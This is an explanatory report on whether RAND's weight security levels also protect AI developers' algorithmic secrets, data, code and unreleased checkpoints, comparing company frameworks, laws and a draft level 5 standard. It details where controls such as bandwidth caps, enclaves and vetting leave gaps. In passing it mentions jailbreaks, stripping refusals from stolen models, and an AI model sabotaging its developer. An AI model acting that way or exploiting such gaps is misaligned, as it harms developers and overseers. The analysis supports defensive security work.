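# Whether security levels built around AI model weights also protect algorithmic secrets, data and other assets

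## What weight security levels are and what else an AI company could lose

Weight security levels are a five-step scale for how well an AI developer can protect its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. RAND, an American policy research organization, set out the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that the developer's defences would probably stop, from a hobbyist at level 1 to a leading state's top-priority operation at level 5. The scale covers only weights, but an AI company also holds training methods, data, code and unreleased models, and a rival or a hostile government might gain a lot by stealing those instead.

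### How developers build a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer gives the network some text, compares the network's guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. After training on trillions of words, the weights hold what the network has learned.

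Training a model takes computing power, data and algorithms. The computing power usually comes from thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and most of the data is text, images and code. Algorithms here include both the design of the network (its architecture) and the methods for preparing the data and adjusting the weights. An algorithmic insight is a technique or design knowledge that makes AI systems better, or cheaper to build or run. It is an algorithmic secret as long as its holder keeps it from the public. A training recipe is the combination of techniques, settings and data choices used to train a particular model.

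Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model that has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably behave as users want. Post-training makes it usable by showing it good answers and rewarding it for producing more of them. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Anyone who has the final weights, knows the architecture and owns or rents enough chips can run the model.

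### What a developer holds

Companies that sell access to their models keep most of what goes into them private, so the clearest inventory comes from projects that publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released together with the material behind them. The release includes the finished weights, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, the checkpoints from each stage, and 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text for pretraining (a token is a word or part of one). It also includes the mix of about 6 trillion tokens prepared for the training run, the code for training, data processing and testing, and the logs of the runs. The paper itself explains the training recipe. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss open-model project, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained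 with AMD's chips, describe releases made up of much the same kinds of material.

A company with a closed model holds the same things but publishes few of them. It keeps the weights of its released models on the servers that process customers' requests and never sends them to customers.

Unreleased checkpoints are weight files too. Some are only partly trained. Others are finished models that the company is still testing or uses only internally, and these may be more capable than anything it sells. Intermediate checkpoints can also be useful. Ettinger and colleagues published theirs so that other people could start from any stage of development and take the model in a different direction.

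The recipe is in documents and configuration files, and in the experience of the people who worked it out. Much of it is also in source code, in a form that a machine can run. The source code also includes the software that keeps thousands of chips working together.

Data is harder to classify. Any company can collect text from the public web, but data that a developer licensed or generated with its own models may have no public equivalent. Choosing which data to keep, discard or repeat also takes know-how, which is separate from the data itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's later study of such know-how (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), counts new methods of cleaning and selecting data as algorithmic insights but excludes the raw datasets.

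A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without a break-in, by training its own model on the outputs the company sells. Developers call this distillation.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels

RAND based its scale on attackers' capabilities. A team led by Sella Nevo interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted attacks by the resources behind them into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. The table shows the upper limits for a single operation against a single target.

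| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
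| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to develop |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 but a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. OC3 puts criminal syndicates together with company insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher who has little money or hacking skill but can already open sensitive files. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap.

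Each security level corresponds to the attacker class with the same number. For example, a level 1 system can likely thwart amateurs, and a level 3 system can likely thwart syndicates and insiders. The claim is more cautious for level 5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" of the most capable institutions. The 2024 report labels the levels SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed them WSL1 to WSL5, for weight security level, to distinguish them from a parallel scale for algorithmic insights.

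The researchers chose each level's countermeasures to protect model weights, but these definitions mention only a system and an attacker, so a reader could easily take "level 4" as a grade for a whole company. They listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from attacks on out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins, and experts scored how feasible each was for each class of attacker. Each countermeasure then went into the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods were probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but within reach of OC4 or OC5, so only a company that worries about states needs to defend against them.

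This exercise and several rounds of adjustment with the experts produced a benchmark for each level, which is a list of minimum measures that includes everything from the levels below. At level 1, a company encrypts its weights as best it can and logs who opens them. At level 2, it moves the weights from laptops to servers. At level 3, staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the company runs a programme against insider threats. At level 4, it adds hardware that caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At level 5, it keeps the weights, except for those in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world. The required number of independent layers of defence rises from two at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

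In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards level 5, informally estimated in the May 2025 talk *Security* that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of level 4. Companies do not publish the information needed to check this estimate.

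The benchmarks are less definitive than a numbered scale suggests. RAND offered them as information for security teams and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed fundamentally about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

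### Why the levels concern weights

One of RAND's two reasons for concentrating on weights is how much a thief would gain. Producing the weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, requires all the expensive inputs to AI development. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, a rumoured 10 terabytes or more of training data for GPT-4, and algorithmic improvements. A thief would benefit from all these inputs without having to supply them. The report estimated that running the model afterwards cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the architecture, but might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

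In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo said that a company can monitor how its customers use a model and train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can run the model out of the company's sight and train the refusals away. When Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation overtakes it, Nevo said that depends on the worry. In a competition between countries, the model's age matters, although a theft might still save the thief years. Nevo was most concerned about someone using a model to do something terrible, and they could still do that even if the company had a better model a few months later.

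Protecting the weights is clearly the priority if the danger is misuse of an existing model. But the case for putting them first is weaker if a rival could learn to build frontier models and keep improving them, because the weights are a single finished model that will become outdated.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A figure for one training run, like the two in the 2024 report, leaves out most of this spending. Epoch AI concluded that a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. The estimate covers one company in one year, so the exact share should be treated with caution. But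 the openly published models show the same gap on a small scale. The 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at market rates. Ettinger and colleagues point out that this was largely the time it took to apply their best recipe, so the cost of finding the recipe is additional.

The other reason is that RAND considered weights easier to guard than the alternatives. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing or preventing an unauthorized copy. Few of the people who use the weights need to read the whole file, and the rest can work through a restricted interface. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many researchers and engineers have to know it to do their jobs. Much of the training data comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the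 developer never had exclusive control of it.

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation that shows why the number of people with access matters. If fifty employees can read the full weights, the company is 98% confident that each of them won't leak the weights, and their decisions are independent, then the chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or a little over a third. A company can respond by cutting the number of people who have full access to the weights. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted that number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A company can hardly restrict access in the same way to a design that most of its research staff work on every day.

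Feasibility is a sensible reason to protect weights first, but it doesn't show that other assets need less protection. Part of the argument is that an architecture is easier to steal than weights, and it doesn't address how much harm that theft would do.

RAND did not draw that conclusion, and it described its narrow coverage as a choice. Keeping the architecture, training data and source code confidential "plays a crucial role in an AI system's overall security posture", according to the chapter on scope, but is "beyond this report's purview". The closing chapter calls for more work on components other than weights. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said the team had decided to "at least start" with weights.

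Some of the measures also protect the other assets. The level 1 benchmark requires access control for the codebase and the main data store as well as the weights. All the levels include general precautions, such as prompt software updates and staff training, that make any theft harder. Unreleased checkpoints are weights, and the settings RAND considered included model training and internal use. RAND also treated imitating a model through its outputs as a form of weight theft, so the level 3 benchmark limits how many queries one set of credentials can make.

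The security levels cover research know-how the least. For the research environment, RAND focused on work with large trained models and set aside research on smaller ones. Yet developers test much of a training recipe on small models because full-size experiments cost too much, and Ettinger and colleagues designed their tests for base models around that practice. Thiergart called algorithmic secrets much harder to secure than weights, because a secret can be as short as a couple of lines of code, and noted that they had not yet been discussed much.

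Whether the weight-based levels are enough therefore depends on three questions. Do the levels, and the company policies and laws that also grade security by how well it protects weights, cover the other assets? Do those assets leak more easily than weights? Would losing them matter as much as losing the weights?

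## What company policies, laws and technical standards say they protect

Company policies, laws and technical standards for frontier AI security protect model weights far more than developers' other assets. Some also mention training techniques, code or data, but most of these mentions appear in non-binding plans or a draft standard, or use undefined phrases.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that regulators have built on them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, included a detailed security standard. Anthropic dropped that standard when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it now keeps its security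 targets in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026.

The table compares four company policies, which are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. It also covers the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), also in the table, proposes a technical standard for the highest of RAND's security levels.

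| Text | Assets it names | Attackers it names | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy 2.2 (ASL-3) | Model weights, plus undefined "sensitive assets" | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most staff; not states that target the company | Voluntary; superseded |
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 | Model weights | Opportunistic thieves up to teams backed by leading states, depending on the model's abilities | Voluntary; the strictest security is only a recommendation to the industry |
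| Anthropic, roadmap | "Model weights, model training, etc." | Insiders and outside attackers | Public goals |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Models with dangerous abilities, through general security controls | No fixed scale | Voluntary |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Model weights | Follows RAND's levels 2 to 4 | Voluntary; levels are recommendations |
| Meta, 2025 version | Models with dangerous abilities | No fixed scale | Voluntary |
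| xAI, August 2025 version | "Critical model information" | Motivated non-state actors | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | Models and their physical infrastructure, with detailed measures for unreleased weights | Outsiders, insiders and others the company expects | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty |
| SB 53 | Unreleased model weights | Internal or external parties | Binding duty to publish a framework and follow it |
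| RAISE Act | Frontier models and their weights | No fixed scale | Binding from January 2027 |
| Thiergart and colleagues, draft 0.1 | Advanced models, AI research and software, inputs and outputs | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | None |

### Company policies

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has the most explicit security standard of any company policy. The standard is part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which covers the first use of these safeguards, describes their security purpose as "protecting model weights from being illicitly obtained".

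To meet the standard, Anthropic had to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic's reason was that the model would add little to the harm these attackers could already do.

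In a footnote, Anthropic distinguished "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, from "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access or can request temporary access. Its level 3 standard covered threats only from basic insiders. RAND's level 3 is not equivalent, because it is supposed to stop insiders who can already open sensitive files.

The footnote also ranks employees by how close they are to the weights. A researcher who knows the whole training recipe but never touches a weight file is a basic insider, even though that researcher could steal the recipe without any further access.

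Anthropic explains in the change log of its current policy why it left sophisticated insiders out. For weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's refusals) than through theft. For AI research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from within. Both reasons concern what an existing model might do or help someone do, and neither covers a rival who wants to learn how to build one.

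Parts of the standard use terms broader than model weights. Anthropic had to put access controls around "sensitive assets" and guard against the disclosure of "sensitive information", which could include source code or a document describing a training method. But the required threat analysis and the overall test were both about protecting weights from theft.

The clearest mention of know-how is in a plan that Anthropic published in October 2024, before the standard took effect, and described as non-binding. Anthropic proposed clearance levels and role-based permissions to control access to "sensitive assets and data including training techniques and hyperparameters" (hyperparameters are settings developers choose before training, such as how large each adjustment to the weights should be). It also planned to monitor access to "model weights and high value IP". The plan still gives the weights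 extra protection, including approval by several people for temporary access and decoy weight files to expose intruders.

Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally because, if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. It also stopped listing controls for future models, an approach it had found too rigid, and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low.

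In the recommendations, the security that a developer needs rises with what its models can do:

- If a model could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the developer should take precautions against "opportunistic theft of model weights".
- If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, security should be "roughly in line with RAND SL4".
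- If models could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, the developer should again reach roughly SL4, and theft of the weights should not help even teams "backed by top-tier states" to cause a catastrophe.

The last recommendation is demanding for level 4, because RAND's scale assigns defense against a leading state's top-priority operations to level 5. Anthropic would allow some flexibility by basing the requirement on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible industry-wide safety regime.

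None of these recommendations mentions the theft of algorithmic secrets. This omission is easy to defend for weapons, where the danger is misuse of an existing model. It is harder to defend for automated research, because Anthropic's stated worry there is that capabilities will improve too fast for anyone to manage, and a rival could also speed up by learning better techniques.

Anthropic promises to act on the recommendations in two situations and otherwise treats them as aspirations. If it clearly leads the field with a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will match those protections or wait.

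Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has somewhat wider aims. By July 2027, the company wants to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements that harden its systems against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." Compromising model training could include stealing training methods, but it more likely means tampering with a training run, because the roadmap defines its security aim as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of models.

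The other companies' frameworks are less specific about security. The December 2023 version of OpenAI's framework was an exception. In it, OpenAI said that better security might require restricting access to "critical know-how such as algorithmic secrets or model weights" once a model became dangerous enough. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced it with a version that calls for general practices such as layered defences and limited access, without tying them to a scale of attacker capability.

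Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly and says its security measures are meant to prevent the exfiltration of weights. The September 2025 version of its policy recommends level 2 for models that add substantially to biological or cyber threats, level 3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. Although the policy ties levels 3 and 4 to a model's usefulness for AI research, it describes them as protecting the model rather than the research.

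Meta's 2025 framework covers cyber, chemical and biological threats. If a model crosses the "high" threshold, Meta limits access to a core research team and adds protections against hacking and exfiltration. The framework has no threshold for automated AI research, the ability that would most interest a rival developer.

xAI's phrase "critical model information" might include an architecture or a training recipe as well as weights, but the company does not define it. xAI also describes measures against large-scale copying of its models' written reasoning, since a competitor could use that text for distillation. That is one of the few commitments in any company framework to protect an asset other than weights from a competitor.

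### Laws and the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can use the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, and must consider outsiders, insiders and any others they expect. An appendix details how to store unreleased weights, control access to them and screen the people who work with them.

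The Code exempts a model from these commitments if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for weights, since a thief could download the more capable model instead, but it makes less sense for know-how, because a model that is less capable overall could still depend on a technique that rival models don't use.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other subjects, how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no minimum level of security,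 so its strength depends on what each company promises. Anthropic keeps its documents for laws such as SB 53 separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so California does not enforce that policy.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These include theft of model weights, but only if it results in death or injury. This part of the law does not cover theft of training code.

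New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law.

SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, so they can keep their methods from the public, but it does not address how well they protect those methods from theft. The same is true of Anthropic's policy, which allows redactions of "technical details of our models and training methodologies" and bars outside reviewers from revealing details such as a model's architecture.

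Proposals for new laws also emphasize model weights. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a model framework for regulating AI developers. Its definition of a critical safety incident begins with the "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights".

### A draft standard for level 5

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads, wants frontier developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers' best current practices fall short of level 5 and probably still will when AI can automate AI research. The task force published draft 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

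Thiergart and colleagues instead design their draft mainly for a developer close to automating its research. Such a company would get more of its value from using its models internally than from selling access to them, and a hostile state would have good reason to target the whole research operation.

Their list of critical assets is correspondingly broad. It includes "covered models", which are frontier models that pass a capability threshold chosen by the company, and AI research and software "that could enable adversaries to develop comparable capabilities". That phrase describes algorithmic secrets and valuable source code by what a thief could do with them. The list also includes inputs, which an attacker could use to corrupt a model, and outputs, which a competitor could use for distillation.

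The draft protects these assets in two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks and may link several sites. The inner zone consists of Weight Enclaves, which hold the systems that work directly with a covered model's weights, including systems for training the model, running it and studying its internal workings.

A Weight Enclave has much stricter rules. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Each enclave stays within a single facility. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is supposed to stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails. Because of this limit, staff have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted storage devices. The equipment racks need shielding because a capable spy can extract information from the radio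 emissions that computers give off.

Most research happens in the outer zone, where researchers can run code without the full human review so that they can try out ideas quickly. AI models that design their own experiments also run them there, in restricted environments outside the enclaves. Research code and results therefore get the protection of an isolated network but not the bandwidth limit or the strict control of software. This compromise is sensible if the aim is to keep research moving, but it gives the assets on the list unequal protection.

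Under the building rules, a company can choose whether to plan for algorithmic theft. Thiergart and colleagues take the rules from ICD 705, the directive that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle highly classified material. Every part of the SL5 Network must be in a "Red Zone" built to these specifications, with controlled entrances, intrusion alarms, soundproof walls and shielding against radio emissions. But the company has to meet only an "applicable subset" of the directive, which depends on whether it is mainly worried about the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage, misbehaving AI and "algorithmic IP theft".

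A company could thus follow the draft's building rules without designing for the theft of algorithms. The draft does not specify which measures belong to each choice. Soundproofing would plausibly matter more for algorithmic secrets than for model weights, since people can pass secrets on in conversation.

The draft also sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, which apply to staff and are separate from RAND's levels. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the few custodians who handle weights. Everyone fills in a detailed background form modelled on the one for US government clearances. The company rechecks SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13 months, and at the top two levels it also interviews the person and their references.

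The obligations grow with the level:

- Staff at SenL-1 and SenL-2 sign a standard non-disclosure agreement and accept monitoring.
- At SenL-3, they also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- At SenL-4, they give notice of travel and agree to rules under which sensitive operations need two people.
- At SenL-5, they follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after they leave the company.

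A person's level depends on their access to covered models and security-critical infrastructure. The draft does not include knowledge of algorithmic secrets among the criteria, although it leaves the full definitions to a separate document. This matters most for restrictions after employment. If the levels work as the draft describes, a custodian who resigns accepts restrictions on future work, while a senior researcher who remembers the whole recipe may not have to.

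Rules on physical access partly make up for this. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A researcher at a lower level could reach the secrets on the network only with a SenL-5 escort, who would log what the researcher did. A large research team would probably struggle to work this way every day, so a company that adopted the draft might give many researchers SenL-5 clearance anyway.

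Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies may need government help to vet staff well enough to keep out spies from a top state. They also limited the first draft to measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Later versions may add rules for documents, code and research discussions, and the draft's broad list of assets is a reason to add them.

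### Protection as a side effect

The general precautions in company policies, like those in RAND's levels, also make secrets harder to steal. Even Anthropic's older ASL-2 standard, its default for less capable models, called for security training for all staff, access based on a person's job, secure offices, isolated systems and continuous checks for vulnerabilities.

Some measures protect know-how even though they have another purpose. Anthropic recommends strong internal barriers at the automated research threshold so that no employee, including the chief executive, can use a powerful model to cause a catastrophe. These barriers could also limit what each employee learns about training methods. Anthropic also regularly assesses the dangers of its models in Risk Reports. In July 2026, it stopped giving the fully unredacted versions to all staff with regular clearance, because some of the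 information is sensitive enough to need more compartmentalization. It now promises them to at least 200 people.

The roadmap contains two more examples. By January 2027, Anthropic wants complete central records of its critical AI development work, with AI systems that search them for signs of insider threats or intrusions. A tool that detects an employee collecting weight files might also detect one collecting training code. The company has also tested how its main workflows would run under extreme security, including on isolated networks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in May, after early discussions, the company was sceptical that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure lost productivity and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. If researchers worked in such an environment, their methods would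 be isolated too.

Other measures protect weights and little else. A bandwidth cap detects or blocks the transfer of a huge file, and decoy weights attract only people who are looking for weights. Requiring two people to approve access to a weight file doesn't stop a researcher from leaking a technique learned in a meeting.

When a company changes its systems, incidental protection that nobody promised can disappear without anybody breaking a rule, and outsiders would have no particular reason to find out. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to write a report showing that it met the security standard, and it planned independent audits. But the standard concerned whether attackers could steal weights, so Anthropic could have moved its research notes to a less secure system and still passed, as long as that system gave no route to the weights.

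The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires a company to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model before it enters the network. The network's isolation then helps protect the data, but the draft sets no separate rule for keeping a valuable training dataset secret.

### Unreleased checkpoints

Checkpoints are weights, so any policy, law or standard that protects weights covers them in principle. But company policies mostly tie their strongest safeguards to a model's abilities, which the company may not know until it has tested the model. A company's most valuable checkpoint could therefore exist for some time before those safeguards apply to it.

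Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy dealt with this more directly than its successor. It covered models that the company trained, stored or released. Anthropic had to run full tests when a model became "notably more capable", which it defined as a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The tests and the decision were supposed to take about a month.

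Anthropic also promised to monitor models during pretraining. If it could not yet give a model the ASL-3 security it needed, it would not train another of equal or greater ability, and it would pause any run that reached that level. As a last resort, it would delete the weights. These rules left a gap, because the first model to cross a threshold might remain under the lower standard while the company tested it. The gap was probably small in practice, because Anthropic had to estimate how much further training would improve a model and assume a danger existed if it could not rule one out.

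The current policy has no equivalent pause rule. Anthropic plans to keep ASL-3 protections or better on models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, but its requirements for internal models concern disclosure more than security. A Risk Report must cover an internal model if the company decides that it poses significantly greater risks from misbehaviour or automated research than earlier models. This includes, at a minimum, any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that a model is much riskier than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. A checkpoint that nobody has tested or used does not trigger either duty.

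Other companies have also begun to cover internal use. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to some AI agents that only its own staff use, and it requires safeguards during development for models that reach its highest threshold. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Both companies' rules depend on someone recognizing what a model can do.

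The laws apply earlier because they depend on computing power. SB 53 applies once a large company begins training a big enough model, regardless of its capabilities. The EU Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, which the European Commission counts from the start of the main pretraining run. Both refer specifically to unreleased weights, which most naturally means weights the developer has not published, including those of commercial products as well as internal checkpoints. However, neither text sets a level of security on a scale like RAND's.

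Under the SL5 draft, a company would train covered models inside a Weight Enclave, so each checkpoint would be in the strictest zone from the moment the company saved it. But the company itself would have to predict, before training began, whether a model would cross the threshold. If the model turned out better than expected, its early checkpoints could already be on less secure machines.

Internal models have become more valuable to thieves as AI companies use them to do research. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had two unreleased successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model. Staff were using the better one, "Model 2", heavily to write software and automate engineering, which sped up development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the source of that news, fully assesses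 Model 2 alongside Mythos 5, so in this case the reporting rule covered a model that no customer could use.

A thief who obtained such a model could not only sell it as a product but also use it to speed up their own research from then on. They might also use it to rediscover techniques they had failed to steal. Because customers have no access to the model, competitors can't imitate it by distillation, which makes theft the main way to get it.

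How close models are to this kind of research depends partly on how it is defined. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the pace would mean two years of gains in one, or an 81-fold gain.

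*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The evaluation group METR had access to non-public data on the models Anthropic had in July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that these models posed low catastrophic risks but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

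By its own account, Anthropic has reached the point at which it recommends that developers have roughly level 4 security for their weights. Its deadline for the main round of security improvements is July 2027. Until then, its most useful research models may run under protections it would consider too weak for the industry as a whole. The recommendation also does not cover the training methods that produced those models.

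## How an asset's size and location change what protects it

The strongest defences for model weights work because the weight file is huge and rarely needs to leave the servers that run it. But a training technique may fit on a few pages, and hundreds of researchers may need it for their daily work. A company can't protect a technique like that by applying the same defences more strictly.

### Keeping weights on servers

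RAND's level 2 requires weights to stay on servers, so anyone who steals or hacks into an employee's laptop finds no weights there. The rule also makes other defences possible, because a company can only guard and monitor the copies it knows about. At level 3, the weights are kept in a few centrally managed places. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy, and no more than 20 people can make one.

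Techniques don't stay in one place like this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists as code, internal documentation and knowledge in its developers' heads, so a thief can go after whichever is easiest to reach. A company could keep the code and documents on servers and let staff view them only remotely, which would make a stolen laptop less useful. But the staff would still know the recipe, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen is enough to reveal some insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend keeping insights in fewer places, but consider complete isolation extremely difficult and possibly infeasible.

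### Interfaces that let people use weights but not copy them

RAND's level 3 benchmark offers three ways to restrict access. Its restricted interfaces still let staff do most of their work. A researcher adapting the model, for example, mainly needs to send it examples and corrections.

One way to give staff access to the weights is to let them use only functions that the security team has checked. The check has to be thorough, because a function that returns a tiny part of the weights could return all of them if someone ran it often enough. Another way is to let staff run any code they like on the machine that holds the weights, but limit how much data the machine sends back. The third is a room with no network connection, where staff can work freely but can't bring storage devices in or out. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the machine and 50 use the room.

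The isolated room protects a terabyte of model weights because people can carry very little information out in their memory or on paper. But a researcher can memorize a two-page method in the room and write it down at home.

Checked functions would give techniques some protection. An engineer can start a training run without reading the code behind its cleverest parts, so a company could hide that code from people who only run the software. It couldn't hide the code from the people who debug and improve it, who are probably a large share of the research staff at a company trying to advance the frontier.

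### Caps on outgoing data

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, many of its more than 100 security controls follow the practice of other security-conscious organizations, but its limits on outgoing data are more specific to weights. Weight files are large, so a thief sending out a whole one must either use an unusual amount of bandwidth, which can set off an alarm, or spread the transfer over a long time. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and hopes to make them strict enough that it would probably detect a thief before the transfer finished, even if the thief had already broken into much of its network.

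A cap on outgoing data is appealing because it doesn't depend on predicting the method of attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing model-generated text, points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB of anything.

Suppose a company lets 1 GB a day leave the machines that hold a 2 TB model. Even a thief who used the entire allowance would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to take the file. Taking a 10 KB description of a technique (roughly 1,600 words) would need less than a second. The table applies the same cap to other assets. It uses the training text size rumoured for GPT-4 and assumes 50,000 lines of code with 40 characters each.

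| Asset | Size | Time to leave at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Raw training text | 10 TB | 10,000 days |
| Model weights | 2 TB | 2,000 days |
| The same weights, compressed 100-fold | 20 GB | 20 days |
| Code for a training system | 2 MB | About 3 minutes |
| Description of a technique | 10 KB | Under 1 second |

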